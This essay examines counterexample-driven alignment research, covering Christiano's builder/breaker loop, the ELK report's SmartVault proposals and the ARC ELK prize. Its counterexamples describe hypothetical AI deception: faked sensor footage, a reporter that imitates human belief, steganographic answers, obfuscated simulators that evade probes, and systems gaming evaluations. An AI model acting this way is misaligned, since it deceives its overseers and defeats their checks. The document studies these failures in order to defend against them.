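# Counterexamples to AI alignment proposals as research worth funding

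## What it means to break an alignment proposal

AI alignment is research on making AI systems do what their overseers want. Most of its output consists of alignment proposals. A proposal describes a method for reaching that goal, and can be a training scheme, a protocol for checking a system's answers, a formal result, or a whole research agenda. Some researchers instead take a proposal, often a colleague's and sometimes their own, and show that it fails. They do this by finding a case that defeats it, telling a credible story of how it would go wrong, or finding an error in its proof. The value of this breaker work is hard to judge because it leaves fewer usable methods than there were before.

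In most engineering, people can test a doubtful design by building it. Alignment researchers often cannot, partly because the systems they worry about most do not exist yet. In *Eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK), a report on getting a model to say what it knows rather than what a human would believe, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) fear that a method that works on human-level AI may break down soon afterwards, with little warning until the danger is close. The clearest example is a method that relies on people seeing through a system's tricks, which can pass every test today and fail once people can no longer see through them. Paul Christiano adds in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that current systems already detect when someone is evaluating them, so a system that merely aimed for wide deployment would do whatever it took to look good in every evaluation.

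Other proposals are not definite enough to run. Beth Barnes called one, discussed below, "more of a research proposal than an algorithm". In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the non-profit that posed the ELK problem, writes that he expects to be unable "for years" to test ways of specifying what a model should aim at. He adds that another component, meant to detect when a model's output looks good for the wrong reasons, is a hope that nobody has yet turned into a well-defined conjecture. A funder choosing between such proposals now can rely only on arguments, and an argument that a proposal fails is among the easier kinds to check.

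### The vocabulary

A counterexample is a concrete case, allowed by a proposal's own assumptions, in which the proposal does not deliver what it claims. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* (Barnes, 2021) illustrates this with a classifier of dog breeds. If every husky in the labelled photographs stands on snow, a classifier that takes white pixels in the bottom half of a picture to mean "husky" fits all the labels but fails on a husky standing on grass. If the proposal had assumed photographs of every breed on every background, the snow would only be a reason to doubt that assumption, not a counterexample to the proposal.

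When researchers have no formal case, they tell a failure story, a step-by-step account of how a system built according to the proposal could behave badly. For example, people train a planning system to produce futures that look good on camera, the system comes to understand cameras better than they do, and it finds a plan that fakes the footage.

Researchers can use counterexamples in a game with two roles, builder and breaker. For example, the builder proposes that people rate predicted videos, the breaker replies with a case where the footage is faked, and the builder adds AI assistants that help people notice the fake. One researcher can play both roles, as Christiano and his co-authors did in the ELK report. Adding the assistants is a repair, which means a change that answers a counterexample, together with whatever that change requires. This repair requires training the assistants and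 finding grounds to trust them.

How much a failure story proves depends on the standard used to judge the proposal. Under the worst-case standard, a proposal fails if any plausible case defeats it, however unlikely. A scheme that trains an AI on ratings of video footage therefore fails if the AI could plausibly learn to fake the footage, even if most systems trained that way never would. A laxer standard would accept the scheme as long as failure was not the most likely outcome.

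### Christiano's loop

The fullest early account of this way of working is *My research methodology* (2021) by Christiano, the founder of ARC. He was trying to prevent what he called egregious misalignment, in which an AI strategically deceives its overseers and resists correction. He described his research as alternating between thinking of a plausible alignment algorithm and thinking of a plausible story about how it fails.

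The loop starts with an ordinary, unaligned way of building a capable system as its benchmark. Christiano rules out a proposed algorithm if he can tell any plausible story in which it produces egregious misalignment or falls too far behind the benchmark to compete. The second condition stops the builder from winning with a method that needs so many resources that nobody would use it.

What he does next depends on where he is stuck:

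- If he has no failure story for a class of algorithms, he looks for one that defeats the whole class. If that fails too, he makes the algorithm more concrete, since details give a breaker more to work with.
- If he has a story, he fills in its details until it either holds together or contradicts itself or something known about the world.
- If the story holds, he revises the algorithm or invents another, using the story as a guide to what the new one must handle.
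- If every algorithm looks doomed, he goes back to the stories. He may then add an explicit assumption about the world and discard the stories that violate it.

If a precise algorithm survives all this, the next step is to implement and test it. He expected the case for its safety to rest on convincing arguments and some years of failed attempts to break it, not on a proof.

A commenter on the post noted that computer scientists call this pattern a counterexample-guided search. The goal is to show that there is a proposal x that is safe in every plausible world y. Searching for x while checking every y is hard, so one picks an x, looks for a single y in which it fails, adds that y to a list, and then looks for a new x that is safe in every world on the list. Each step involves searching only for an x or only for a y. The breaker supplies the list, which remains useful after the proposal that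 prompted it has been abandoned. Abram Demski's *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* (2022) later described the game similarly, as marking regions of the space of plans that will not work.

Christiano worked through three rounds, the first of which is the video-rating scheme. In the second, the builder adds assistants trained by iterated amplification, which handles a hard question by breaking it into pieces that weaker helpers can manage. The breaker responds with a model that learned physics by searching over a vast number of candidate models. That model predicts events off camera, such as what code is running on a computer, but the search that produced it does not divide into pieces that an assistant could handle. Overseers who use the model cannot see the off-camera events that would tell them a plan is bad, and if they refuse to use it, they lose to competitors who do.

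### A story that collapsed and came back

Imitative generalization was the proposed answer, and Christiano's treatment of it shows the loop at its most careful. The idea is to search over descriptions of the world that a human can understand, instead of over neural networks that nobody can read. Call a candidate description z. In Barnes's version it is a set of written instructions for telling dog breeds apart, and the search looks for the z with the highest score:

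score(z) = log P(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z)

The first term measures how plausible a human finds the instructions before seeing any labels. The second adds up, over all the labelled photographs, how probable a human following the instructions would find the correct label y for each photograph x. Models trained to imitate human judgements estimate both terms, because no person could rate every candidate set of instructions. If every husky in the labelled photographs stands on snow, "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" and "a husky is a picture with white pixels at the bottom" do equally well on the second term, but the description of the dog scores higher on the first. People then use the winning instructions to label new photographs, and they label a husky on grass correctly.

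Christiano wanted to apply the same method to video, with z as a human-readable account of how the world works. The account would be good enough to predict the next frame and to let people work out whether someone had hacked the camera.

In his first failure story, the best z describes the world atom by atom, and there is an easy way to read the recorded video directly from the simulated computer that stores it. This description already predicts the video without explaining how atoms make up the people, rooms and cameras that overseers care about. Adding a passage that explains this would not raise the second term of the score, because the predictions are already complete. It would lower the first term, because a description with more claims is less probable. The search therefore leaves out the explanation that the overseers need.

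This story was inconsistent, because a computer cannot run a detailed low-level simulation of a world that includes the computer itself. Christiano then revised it. Any feasible model must treat some parts of the world in a rough, high-level way, but its high-level concepts need not be human ones. They could be lower-level than people are used to, or simpler but alien. The score would still penalise translating them into human terms. He thought this version could probably happen, so he went back to improving or replacing imitative generalization.

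The failure, then, came from how the score was calculated, and the atoms were not needed to produce it. One commenter asked why the overseers would not notice that they could not predict the things they cared about and send the system back to search again. The question is fair, because the story as told stops short of a disaster. The amplification round offers a possible answer, which is that overseers who reject the best-predicting model lose to those who accept it. But this adds an assumption about competition, and a reader who doubts that assumption has reason to doubt the story.

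### Why judge by the worst case

Christiano gave three reasons for such a strict standard. It is often easier to think of one story in which an algorithm fails than to work out how it behaves in practice, so researchers can iterate faster. They can also work with simple or extreme toy cases, because a method that is meant to work everywhere has to work there too. And a method that survives a wide range of imagined failures has a good chance of working even if nobody can foresee what future AI will look like. Jacob Hilton (2024), in *A Bird's Eye View of ARC's Research*, described ARC's version more narrowly. When a method's success at scale depends on unknown empirical facts, such as how advanced systems generalise, ARC tries to assume the worst instead of extrapolating from today's systems.

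People also assume the worst for other reasons, and confusing these reasons leads to bad inferences. Buck Shlegeris's *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021) distinguishes several. If a hostile AI is searching for a gap in the defences, even a rare gap matters, because the search will find it. But training does not search for dangerous models, so if they are rare among the models it might produce, their rarity lowers the risk. People also assume the worst in order to cover milder cases. A cipher designer, for example, assumes that an eavesdropper reads every message, without believing it, because a cipher that is safe under that assumption is safe under milder ones.

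Christiano's standard is mostly the cryptographer's, so a counterexample shows that a proposal would fail under some possible set of facts, without showing that it would probably fail if someone built it. He said as much about his own first example, where he thought failure was likely eventually but far from certain. A funder who takes "broken" to mean "would fail in practice" is reading too much into the result.

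In 2021, Christiano guessed that the programme had a 25–50% chance of finding a strategy for which nobody could tell a plausible story of egregious misalignment. He based this on "a soup of optimistic intuitions", and he also saw perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and that only empirical work would matter. In 2026, he gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes human researchers obsolete. This is not a revision of the 2021 guess, because it concerns one particular agenda and has a deadline. He also sees a 20–30% chance that existing methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman, which is the situation the worst-case work is meant to prepare for.

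The programme had a second "victory condition". If researchers keep finding failure stories and no algorithm handles them all, they can try to unify the stories into a general account of why alignment might be impossible, or of which extra assumptions about the world any working method would need. In that case, the breaker's work is itself the final product. Christiano thought this was a real possibility because, in his experience, theoretical problems surprisingly often yield either a solution or a clear picture of why there is none.

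### Objections

An alignment scheme that fails on simple reasoning will probably fail on complicated reasoning too, so a counterexample can count against a scheme even if the model in it is unrealistic. The most common complaint about these stories is that no neural network will learn to simulate physics atom by atom, or to reason by formal deduction from a list of axioms. Christiano replied that capable networks will be messy but will probably contain steps resembling deduction, probabilistic updating and physical modelling. He also said he had seen no alignment scheme that relies on a model's complexity to work. A bigger, messier model is more likely to have some part with any given desirable property, such as a neuron whose behaviour is easy to understand, but less likely to have that property in every part.

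The reply is good, but it is based only on the schemes Christiano knew in 2021. It would not apply to a scheme that did exploit some regularity of real networks, and the Alignment Research Center concedes on its website that its approach may miss such strategies. Christiano now says that in 2016 he underrated scientific understanding of AI systems relative to new methods, and that work on such understanding should make up the large majority of alignment work.

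Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, asked in the comments how anyone can tell when a story is good enough. Someone can always say that the designers overlooked some situation, that the model learned a rule that fails in it, and that the situation then arose. That story fits every proposal, so it doesn't help tell them apart. Christiano answered that a story has to include what the model learned, why training favoured it, and how that leads to catastrophe. He allows himself to ask for more detail on any point, but only a limited number of times before he has to admit that the story seems plausible enough. He treats a story as plausible until something shows otherwise, and he agreed that deciding when to stop takes judgment. Shah supported the method but doubted that he could apply it himself.

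If an experienced researcher could not reproduce the judgement, a grant-maker from outside the field will find it even harder when reading a failure story. The grant-maker has three questions to settle. The first is how to tell a decisive counterexample from a nitpick. A decisive counterexample forces a proposal's authors to drop it, weaken it or rebuild it with considerable effort, while a nitpick can be fixed with a small change that leaves the main claim intact. The second is how to credit a successful break, which may survive only as an altered clause in somebody else's design. The third is whether breaker work is underpaid for what it contributes.

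## How the ELK report built and broke its own proposals

The ELK report, which Christiano and colleagues released in December 2021, is the fullest published record of the builder and breaker game. They propose nine ways of training a model to report what it knows, give a counterexample to each, and use each counterexample to shape the next proposal.

### The guarded diamond

The report's example is the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond with many sensors and actuators (computer-controlled moving parts). The owner can watch the diamond through a camera but cannot work the actuators well enough to stop a skilled thief, so an AI operates them. The AI is built around a predictor, a neural network that takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the footage that would follow. People rate samples of predicted footage, another model learns to imitate their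 ratings, and the AI carries out the actions whose predicted footage that model rates highest.

Many action sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it still shows a diamond after the real one is gone. People would rate either outcome highly. The authors did not want to depend on installing more cameras, because a capable enough system might fool all of them, and the owner would be in a permanent arms race with the vault's own AI. Sending a guard to look has the same weakness, because the system could incapacitate the guard and fake the guard's report.

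"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" starts instead from what the predictor has to work out. If the predictor correctly predicts that a thief's hack will make the camera show a diamond, the hack must appear somewhere in its calculations. The paper therefore adds a reporter, a second output that uses the same calculations to answer questions in ordinary language. If the owner asks "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" and the reporter answers "No", the owner can reject the plan without understanding how the theft works. ELK is the problem of training the reporter so that its answers reflect what the predictor has worked out.

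To win a round, the breaker has to describe a reporter that gives a plainly wrong answer to a question that the model understands and has the right answer to. This rule excludes borderline cases. A doubtful answer about whether an object that an AI had assembled atom by atom was "really" a strawberry would not count against a proposal, but a wrong answer about whether a thief had taken the diamond would.

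### Two reporters that give the same answers in training

For the test case, the authors suppose that the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, a set of variables, or nodes, joined by arrows that show which variables depend on which. Given the values of some nodes, one can calculate the probabilities of the possible values of the others, which is called inference. The predictor fixes the nodes for the footage so far and for the planned actions, then infers everything else, including the footage to come. The authors suppose that people also reason with a Bayes net, but a different one.

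A person's net might have a single node for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor's net might instead have one node for every point in space, recording what is at that point. An honest reporter would find the points where the diamond is and set the person's node to match. The ELK report calls this reporter the direct translator because it converts the predictor's conclusions into human terms.

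The reporter they fear is the human simulator. It takes only the footage and the actions from the predictor, and then infers what a person who saw them would believe. Here is how the two reporters answer the question "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?":

| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator | In the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tampering, and the diamond is safe | Yes | Yes | Yes |
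| A theft with tampering that people can see | No | No | Yes |
| A theft with tampering that people cannot see | No | Yes | No |

The first and last rows follow a table in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, and the middle row adds the kind of tampering that the training data include. The two reporters differ only in the last row. People labeling footage can't add that row to the data, because they would give the human simulator's answer. Mistakes in the labels make things worse, because the human simulator scores better by copying them. The ELK report sets mistakes aside for most of its length. It suggests that enough care might bring errors down to about one in a billion, and even perfect labels leave the two reporters tied.

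The objection that real networks are messier than this applies here too, and *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* answered it much as Christiano had. The report acknowledged that messiness could change when the trouble starts. As a caricature, a method that works on tidy networks of up to a billion parameters might work on messy ones of up to a trillion. The method would still fail the worst-case standard, but the thousandfold difference would matter to anyone planning to use it on a particular system.

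### Training on easy questions

The builder starts with the proposal most people would try first. A weak AI runs the vault, so people can follow everything that happens and any tampering is obvious. People label these scenes, the reporter learns from the labels, and the builder hopes it will still answer honestly in scenes that people cannot follow. This hope is reasonable because the predictor already understands the scene, and translating that understanding may be the most natural way for the reporter to answer.

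The breaker's counterexample is the pair of Bayes nets above, in which training produces the human simulator as the reporter. It exploits the assumption that a reporter which answers the easy questions correctly must be answering from the predictor's knowledge. Gradient descent, the usual procedure for training a network, makes many small adjustments to reduce its errors. The ELK report says it is not obvious whether gradient descent would find the human simulator or a reporter that does answer from the predictor's knowledge. The counterexample therefore reveals a gap in the argument for the baseline, and an experiment might show that the gap is harmless for a particular network.

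### Giving people better information

The builder next proposes making the labels better than an onlooker's judgment. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the others, and then labels the footage. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred flaws that a person could think of. The operator considers flaws 7, 9 and 42 and exploits flaw 9. An onlooker who thinks only of flaws 12, 17 and 90 sees nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates the onlooker gets this example wrong, while the direct translator gets it right.

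The breaker answers with a better simulator, which does the best inference it can in the human Bayes net. It therefore checks all hundred flaws and matches the operator's labels. But the vault's AI might exploit a fact missing from the human net, such as an unknown property of transistors that lets an innocent-looking series of operations corrupt the computer's memory. The improved simulator would miss that attack. An operator could explain a trick the onlooker had missed, and the onlooker would then understand it, so the operator's advantage over the onlooker differs from the AI's advantage over people. The proposal had assumed the two were similar.

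So the builder uses AI assistants to extend what people understand. The assistants run experiments, find arguments and explain the results until the human net includes the facts about transistors. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" grants that such assistants can be trained safely and will report honestly, which is a large concession. The breaker replies that gradient descent may learn some things far more efficiently than any process people can follow. The paper compares a future version of AlphaFold, the system that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that can also explain why a given protein folds as it does. The second could cost much more to train.

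This counterexample depends on Christiano's rule that a method must not fall too far behind the unaligned benchmark. With unlimited computation, the assistants could presumably close the gap. Someone who thinks governments or companies would pay several times as much for a safe system can accept the breaker's whole story and still think the proposal worth pursuing.

The builder then tries imitative generalization to avoid the effort of ordinary science. It fails much as it did in Christiano's earlier story, because the net that predicts best may have no node for "diamond" or "robber". By this point, the ELK report has concluded that better data would not be enough, and it turns to the reporter's internal workings.

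### Penalising complexity and computation

If two reporters make the same errors on the labelled questions, training can still choose between them by some other feature. The usual method is to add a penalty, so that training reduces the sum

total = errors on labelled questions + λ × penalty

where λ sets how much the penalty counts. When both reporters answer every training question correctly, the one with the lower penalty wins. The builder therefore needs a penalty that is always lower for the direct translator.

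One proposal is to penalize complex reporters, because a human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think, while a direct translator only has to specify how each human concept appears in the predictor's net. The breaker responds with a case where the predictor's net is enormous. The simulator's size depends only on the human net, but the translator has to connect human concepts to a model increasingly unlike the human one, for example by going from fields to atoms to molecules to solid objects and finally to the number of people in a room. If the predictor's net is large enough, the translator is more complex than the simulator, and the penalty selects the simulator.

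"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" makes this argument precise with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to simple rules about their neighbours. The predictor knows the rules and tracks individual cells. People see only the number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, and they think in terms of objects that move, flicker or decay in familiar ways. A direct translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object, so its length grows in proportion to the number of cells. A human simulator has to store only how the objects behave, and its authors argue that this grows more slowly, so the simulator is shorter if the objects are large enough.

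The penalty fails because nothing in the proposal limits how large the predictor can be relative to the human model. The ELK report admits that the physical world does have limits, so its example about layers of physics could not grow forever. But it suggests that other mismatches could have the same effect, and notes that translating the internals of existing networks already looks complicated.

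Penalising computation time works better for the builder. The translator might have to consult a great many nodes in a 10-trillion-node predictor to answer one question, but it can reuse inference the predictor has already done, while the human simulator has to do its own. To apply the same counterexample, the breaker must now add that inference in the human net is fairly easy, at least for the questions in the training data. Harder questions exist, such as what an encrypted message says, but they do not help the builder if the translator cannot answer them either.

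The authors said that this counterexample left much more hope than the earlier ones. They could not rule out that some clever set of training questions would be hard to answer by imitating people but easy to answer by looking inside the predictor, and they left the search for one as an open research problem. The strategy was broken only in the sense that nobody had found such questions.

### Penalising a late start

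The next penalty relies on the order of the predictor's computation. The predictor computes the footage last, after everything that affects it, so a reporter that needs the finished footage is suspicious. The builder penalizes each reporter for all the computation that went into the parts of the predictor it reads. The penalty also counts the reporter's own computation, since otherwise a reporter could read only the earliest parts and redo the rest itself.

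Suppose a robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond, and the screen later rips. The direct translator can answer "No" as soon as the predictor has computed the theft. The human simulator can't do so until the predictor has computed the rip, because people wouldn't notice anything wrong before then. The penalty is larger for the later answer, so it favours the direct translator.

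The ELK report breaks this proposal with a different bad reporter. This one reads the predictor's work from the beginning and stops as soon as it finds an argument either that the diamond will be in the room or that people will believe it is. Suppose a careful robber first tampers with the camera so that nobody will ever see a sign of theft, and intends to take the diamond only if nobody will notice. At the moment of tampering, the predictor has not yet computed whether the theft will happen, but it is already clear what people will believe. The bad reporter therefore reports that the diamond is safe and stops before the honest reporter does.

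The penalty depended on the assumption that the truth about an event always becomes clear before people's beliefs about it. The breaker needs only some cases where the order is reversed, plus at least one in the training data where the shortcut saves time without giving a wrong answer. Later proposals varied the penalty, for example by basing it on the number of variables a reporter reads. Versions that let the reporter choose what to read failed in much the same way. The Alignment Research Center described the new counterexamples as technically different from the old one but identical in structure, and admitted that this made it unclear whether such a proposal had overcome the existing objection.

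### Getting what you train for

The same recipe produced most of these bad reporters. It appears in the Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which announced a contest that paid for strategies the existing counterexamples could not defeat. If a builder proposes to train a model by minimising some score L, the breaker supposes that the model chooses its outputs to minimise L, and looks for a case where those outputs are not honest. When L measures agreement with an onlooker's labels, the model imitates an onlooker, and if an informed operator writes the labels, it imitates an informed operator. When L rewards an early answer, the model stops at the first conclusion it reaches.

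A builder can respond by explaining why training would not produce a model like that, or why the method works even if it does. The last strategy in the main part of the report attempts the second response. It checks a reporter's answers across many situations for patterns that reveal imitation, in the hope that honesty becomes the easiest way to pass the checks.

Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with an action that looks innocent, such as reading the same memory location over and over, but helps to corrupt the camera. When the AI takes this action, the predictor gives a 49% chance of tampering and a 1% chance that the vault stops the thief, so the camera shows a diamond about half the time. A person who doesn't understand the action gives each explanation a 1% chance. The human simulator takes the footage from the predictor and treats the two explanations as equally likely, so it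 reports tampering in about 25% of cases and a safe diamond in about 25%. It almost never reports both, because either one is enough to explain the picture. If the two were independent, they would coincide about 6% of the time. The direct translator reports 49% and 1%, with no correlation between them. A trainer could therefore penalise reporters whose answers show the suspicious negative correlation.

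Following the recipe, the breaker proposes a reporter that looks for these correlations and adjusts its answers to hide them. To do this, the reporter has to find out where people's expectations are wrong, which could mean running the enormous predictor many times and so take more computation than answering honestly. The breaker therefore supposes that a model only twice the size of the human net can find people's errors, while the predictor is a trillion times the human net's size. The ELK report calls the general argument against consistency checks "very far from watertight".

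The recipe gives a complete counterexample to the baseline in a few lines. Against the consistency check, it needs an extra model of just the right size and a cheating method that the authors only sketched. I would not give these two results the same weight, even though the report labels both "counterexample".

### The list of conditions

Each broken strategy added a condition to the test case, and the Alignment Research Center collected these conditions for anyone proposing a new strategy.

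| Condition that a new strategy must survive | Strategy that it defeats |
|---|---|
| Translation between the two nets can be extremely complicated | Adopting the best-predicting net; penalising complexity |
| The human net is far simpler than the predictor's | Penalising complexity |
| One human concept can depend on a fixed share of a vast predictor | Penalising computation time |
| Imitating human inference is easy on any question people can think of | Penalising computation time |
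| What people will believe can become clear before what is true | Penalising a late start |
| The vast predictor has a short description | Penalising reporters that work with many predictors |
| Some tampering looks innocent to people | Training on easy questions |
| After tampering, no further action may reveal it | Running experiments afterwards |
| Hidden tampering may not resemble visible tampering | Comparing suspect plans with obvious ones |

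The last two rows come from proposals that other researchers sent in after the report, which Christiano answered in the Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*. One idea was to have a second AI design an experiment to expose any tampering. But an AI can also fake evidence of tampering in a healthy vault, so the builder has to assume that exposing a real problem takes fewer steps than faking one. Christiano imagined an AI that needs 10 steps to undo 200 steps of tampering, and 100 steps to undo 1,100. With enough tampering, exposing the problem takes longer than faking one, so the vault with the most tampering looks the safest.

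Another proposal relied on comparing a plan for hidden tampering with a nearly identical plan in which the tampering is visible. Christiano's extreme counterexample was an AI that first installs a device that cuts its own power unless the AI's next 50,000 actions match a code fixed in advance. Changing any of those actions prevents the tampering, so there is no visible version to compare.

A new strategy has to work when all nine conditions hold at once, unless the builder can show that some of them are impossible or contradict each other, an option that is easy to underrate. The condition that the predictor has a short description defeats a penalty on reporters that would work equally well with many different predictors. The penalty falls on a human simulator, which needs only the footage and so would work with many predictors, but not on a direct translator, which is specific to one. The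 breaker's reporter avoids the penalty by checking that it has the expected predictor and answering nonsense if it does not. To do this it has to memorise the predictor, which is easy only if the predictor is simple to describe, like a few physical laws that govern a vast number of atoms.

However, a predictor of scenes with people in them has to know what people are like as well as physical laws, and a description that includes human psychology may not be shorter than the human net. Christiano and colleagues raised this difficulty and doubted that it would rescue the strategy, but said the question was not completely settled. The list's condition about easy inference also comes with an admission that a designer might still find a way to generate hard questions.

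### How likely the bad cases are

The contest announcement says that situations like these "may or may not come up in practice". In his replies to the later proposals, Christiano also made clear that he was claiming only that the failures were possible, and he did not estimate their probability. He also doubted that anyone had expected those proposals to survive every counterexample.

Some cases also depend on what it means for a model to know something. The report gives no formal definition and relies on human judgment, arguing that the failures it describes are too clear for the definition to matter. A case discussed in the comments on *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's post announcing the report, was less clear-cut. A commenter proposed matching the machine's states to human ones by comparing what the machine's model and the human's model predict will follow.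 A reply described a vault whose camera and controls someone has connected to a box that simulates what people expect. The method would match this vault with a healthy one. The commenter agreed but argued that a model which predicts the same things in both states no longer has any hidden knowledge of the difference. The response was that the model had brought about the tampering and had needed to reason about it to predict how it would reach that state. Both positions are defensible, so a breaker who relies on a case like this must also argue that the model still knows about the tampering.

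"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" still proposes a use for the broken strategies. If its authors were given a powerful AI and little time to prepare, they would train many reporters with different data and different mixtures of the same penalties, and treat a plan as dangerous if any reporter reported tampering. They reasoned that a reporter that fails will most likely say what people would have believed anyway, so even one report of tampering should be taken seriously. They thought this might work in straightforward cases but would almost certainly fail for large models that do their own learning or planning internally.

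Christiano and his co-authors were most excited about examining why a reporter's answers fit together, though they admitted that this approach was vague. The Alignment Research Center later described formalising the presumption of independence, a problem that sounds related, as central to its work on ELK. Christiano put the chance that ELK has a worst-case solution at perhaps 50%. He and his co-authors also said that if a fundamental difficulty prevents a solution, nobody had yet found a counterexample that captures it cleanly, and that finding one would be major progress.

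## The ELK prize, which paid for proposals that needed a new counterexample

In January 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had a counterexample to every strategy it had thought of, and it invited anyone interested to play the builder. It offered $5,000 to $50,000 for a proposed way of training an honest reporter and took entries until 15 February. An entry could win without solving ELK as long as it survived the counterexamples already on ARC's list, so that a breaker would need to say something new about the test case to defeat it.

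### The rules

A funder who expects no full solution cannot pay on success, and it is hard to say how promising a half-solution is. ARC got around this by pricing an entry according to what the breaker would have to add. The Alignment Research Center set out roughly three levels of payment:

| What the entry achieved | Prize |
|---|---|
| It failed only after the breaker made a new assumption about the test case | $5,000 |
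| It was promising but already familiar to ARC, came with a new counterexample, or clarified the problem | Something in between |
| It was unfamiliar to ARC, and either looked promising enough or took a new idea to break | $50,000 |

The penalty on late computation illustrates the first row. It would have qualified for a prize before anyone had thought of the careful robber, because the breaker could defeat it only by assuming that people's beliefs can become clear before the truth does. Once that assumption was on the list, the penalty would have earned nothing.

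The list could also grow during the contest. If several people sent in similar ideas, ARC might describe the idea publicly, credit its source and add a counterexample to the list. Every later entry then had to handle that counterexample too. ARC had already done this with four proposals that predated the contest, paying David Dalrymple $5,000, Ramana Kumar $3,000, John Maxwell $2,000 and Yonadav Shavit $1,000. People could send several entries but could not expect much more than their best one would have earned alone. ARC kept the final decision and warned that the rules were not fully precise.

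In *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, who sat on ARC's board, wrote that the contest existed mostly to find researchers ARC might hire. ARC, which then consisted of Christiano and Mark Xu, worried that good candidates were ruling themselves out because they overestimated how much experience they needed. Karnofsky thought the game suited newcomers because they could make one move in it without solving the whole problem. This explains why ARC was willing to pay for ideas it had already considered. A person who reaches a known idea independently shows that they understand the problem, even if ARC learns nothing about ELK from the entry.

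### What ARC paid for

The Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals and paid out a total of $274,000. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, well below the $50,000 maximum, and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. About 16% of the proposals won a prize, averaging $7,800, and 28% won either a prize or a mention. The average payout across all proposals was about $1,400, which is modest for work that Karnofsky had warned would be time-consuming and possibly frustrating.

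Early entrants did somewhat better. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, the judges assessed 30 distinct proposals from 25 people in the first round and made seven awards totaling $70,000, an average of $10,000 each and about one award for every four proposals. Sam Marks received the largest, $20,000. Karnofsky's proposals would have earned $15,000, but his seat on the board made him ineligible. Winning may have become harder over time, but keener people may also have entered first. ARC also admitted that its standards had shifted slightly between the two halves of the contest, so the difference is weak evidence of how much harder the growing list of counterexamples had made it to win.

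Jacob Hilton, one of the first-round winners, later wrote ARC's overview of its research. This is consistent with the contest's aim of recruiting, though it doesn't show that the contest brought him to ARC.

### Where a mention ended and a prize began

A series of proposals shows most clearly where the judges drew the line. These proposals rely on the row of the table where the two reporters differ, in which a hidden theft changes the direct translator's answer but not the human simulator's. Some entrants therefore proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, for example by favouring answers that are hard to predict or that change when the predictor's internal state changes.

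A reporter that guesses can defeat this. It infers which situations a person watching the footage would consider possible, uses the predictor's internal state as a random number to pick one, and answers as if that one were real. If people would put the chance of a theft at 30%, it reports a theft about 30% of the time, whether or not the diamond was stolen. It earns the reward because its answers vary and depend on the predictor's state. It also matches the training labels, because those cover only scenes where people are confident of the answer. The Alignment Research Center had already listed this counterexample, so the best proposals of this kind got only an honourable mention.

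A better version rewards useful answers. The trainer has a second AI use the reporter's answers to do some task, and scores the reporter by how well the second AI does. The most common task was to guess the predictor's activations, the numbers that its network computes internally. Other entrants had the second AI predict later footage or defend the sensors. Random answers work less well here, because a second AI with limited computing power may be unable to work back from a randomly chosen answer to the internal state that produced it.

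The breaker replied with steganography, hiding a message inside something that looks innocent. The reporter might write "the diamond is safe" to send a 1 and "the diamond remains safe" to send a 0. It could also encode a message in made-up answers to questions that people are unsure about. Either way, the second AI can receive more information than honest answers would carry, and people learn nothing true about the vault. ARC judged that channels like these are essentially always available. The breaker had made no substantial assumptions, and proposals that failed this way got only a mention.

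Some entrants had anticipated the problem. They limited the reporter to a small set of possible answers, so it had no choice of wording. They also required its answers to be consistent with one another, so it could not invent each one separately. The reporter could then cheat only by hiding its message in the choice of an entire imaginary world that fits the footage and its other answers, which might take too much computation to be practical.

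The breaker therefore had to suppose that it is sometimes easy. ARC's extreme example was a set of questions about the far side of the moon, where any answers would be consistent with the footage from the vault. A trainer could leave out irrelevant questions like these, but when people think tampering is plausible, the footage also leaves many relevant details open, including whether anyone has tampered with the camera. A reporter could use its answer to that question as part of the code. ARC called the breaker's supposition a "substantive additional pessimistic assumption" and gave these proposals prizes.

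The line between the two outcomes is sensible. Both counterexamples use hidden messages, but the first works almost anywhere, while the second works only if the reporter happens to have enough freedom over the details it reports. The entrants' repair had forced the breaker to make a narrower claim. It also raised the payment at least fivefold, based on the judges' sense of which channels are always present. They had no measurement to settle that, and someone who thought the reporter could vary details as often as wording would have drawn the line elsewhere.

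### Hiding the human simulator

Another group of entrants proposed looking for signs of the human simulator inside the reporter. A human simulator contains a model of how people think, so it should be easy to adapt to predict human behaviour more generally, such as how unsure a person would say they were. A trainer could attach a second model to the reporter's activations and penalise the reporter if that model became good at predicting people. The trainer could instead measure how much the reporter has to be altered before it predicts people well.

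The counterexample in the Alignment Research Center's results is an obfuscated human simulator. It gives the same answers as the ordinary one, but its internal workings are so scrambled that nobody can easily reuse them. The extreme form would use indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic technique that ARC says would leave the reporter useful only for answering questions. ARC thought much simpler scrambling would be enough to defeat the entries it received. The second model would then find nothing in either the obfuscated simulator or an honest reporter, so the test could not tell them apart.

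Scrambling makes the simulator bigger and slower, so the breaker also needs the scrambled version to be smaller and faster than the direct translator. The list already included that possibility, since the translator could be more complex and slower than the simulator by any margin. This is probably why these proposals got only mentions. Two entries tried a related penalty on reporters that are easy to convert to work with many different predictors, but scrambling defeated them too.

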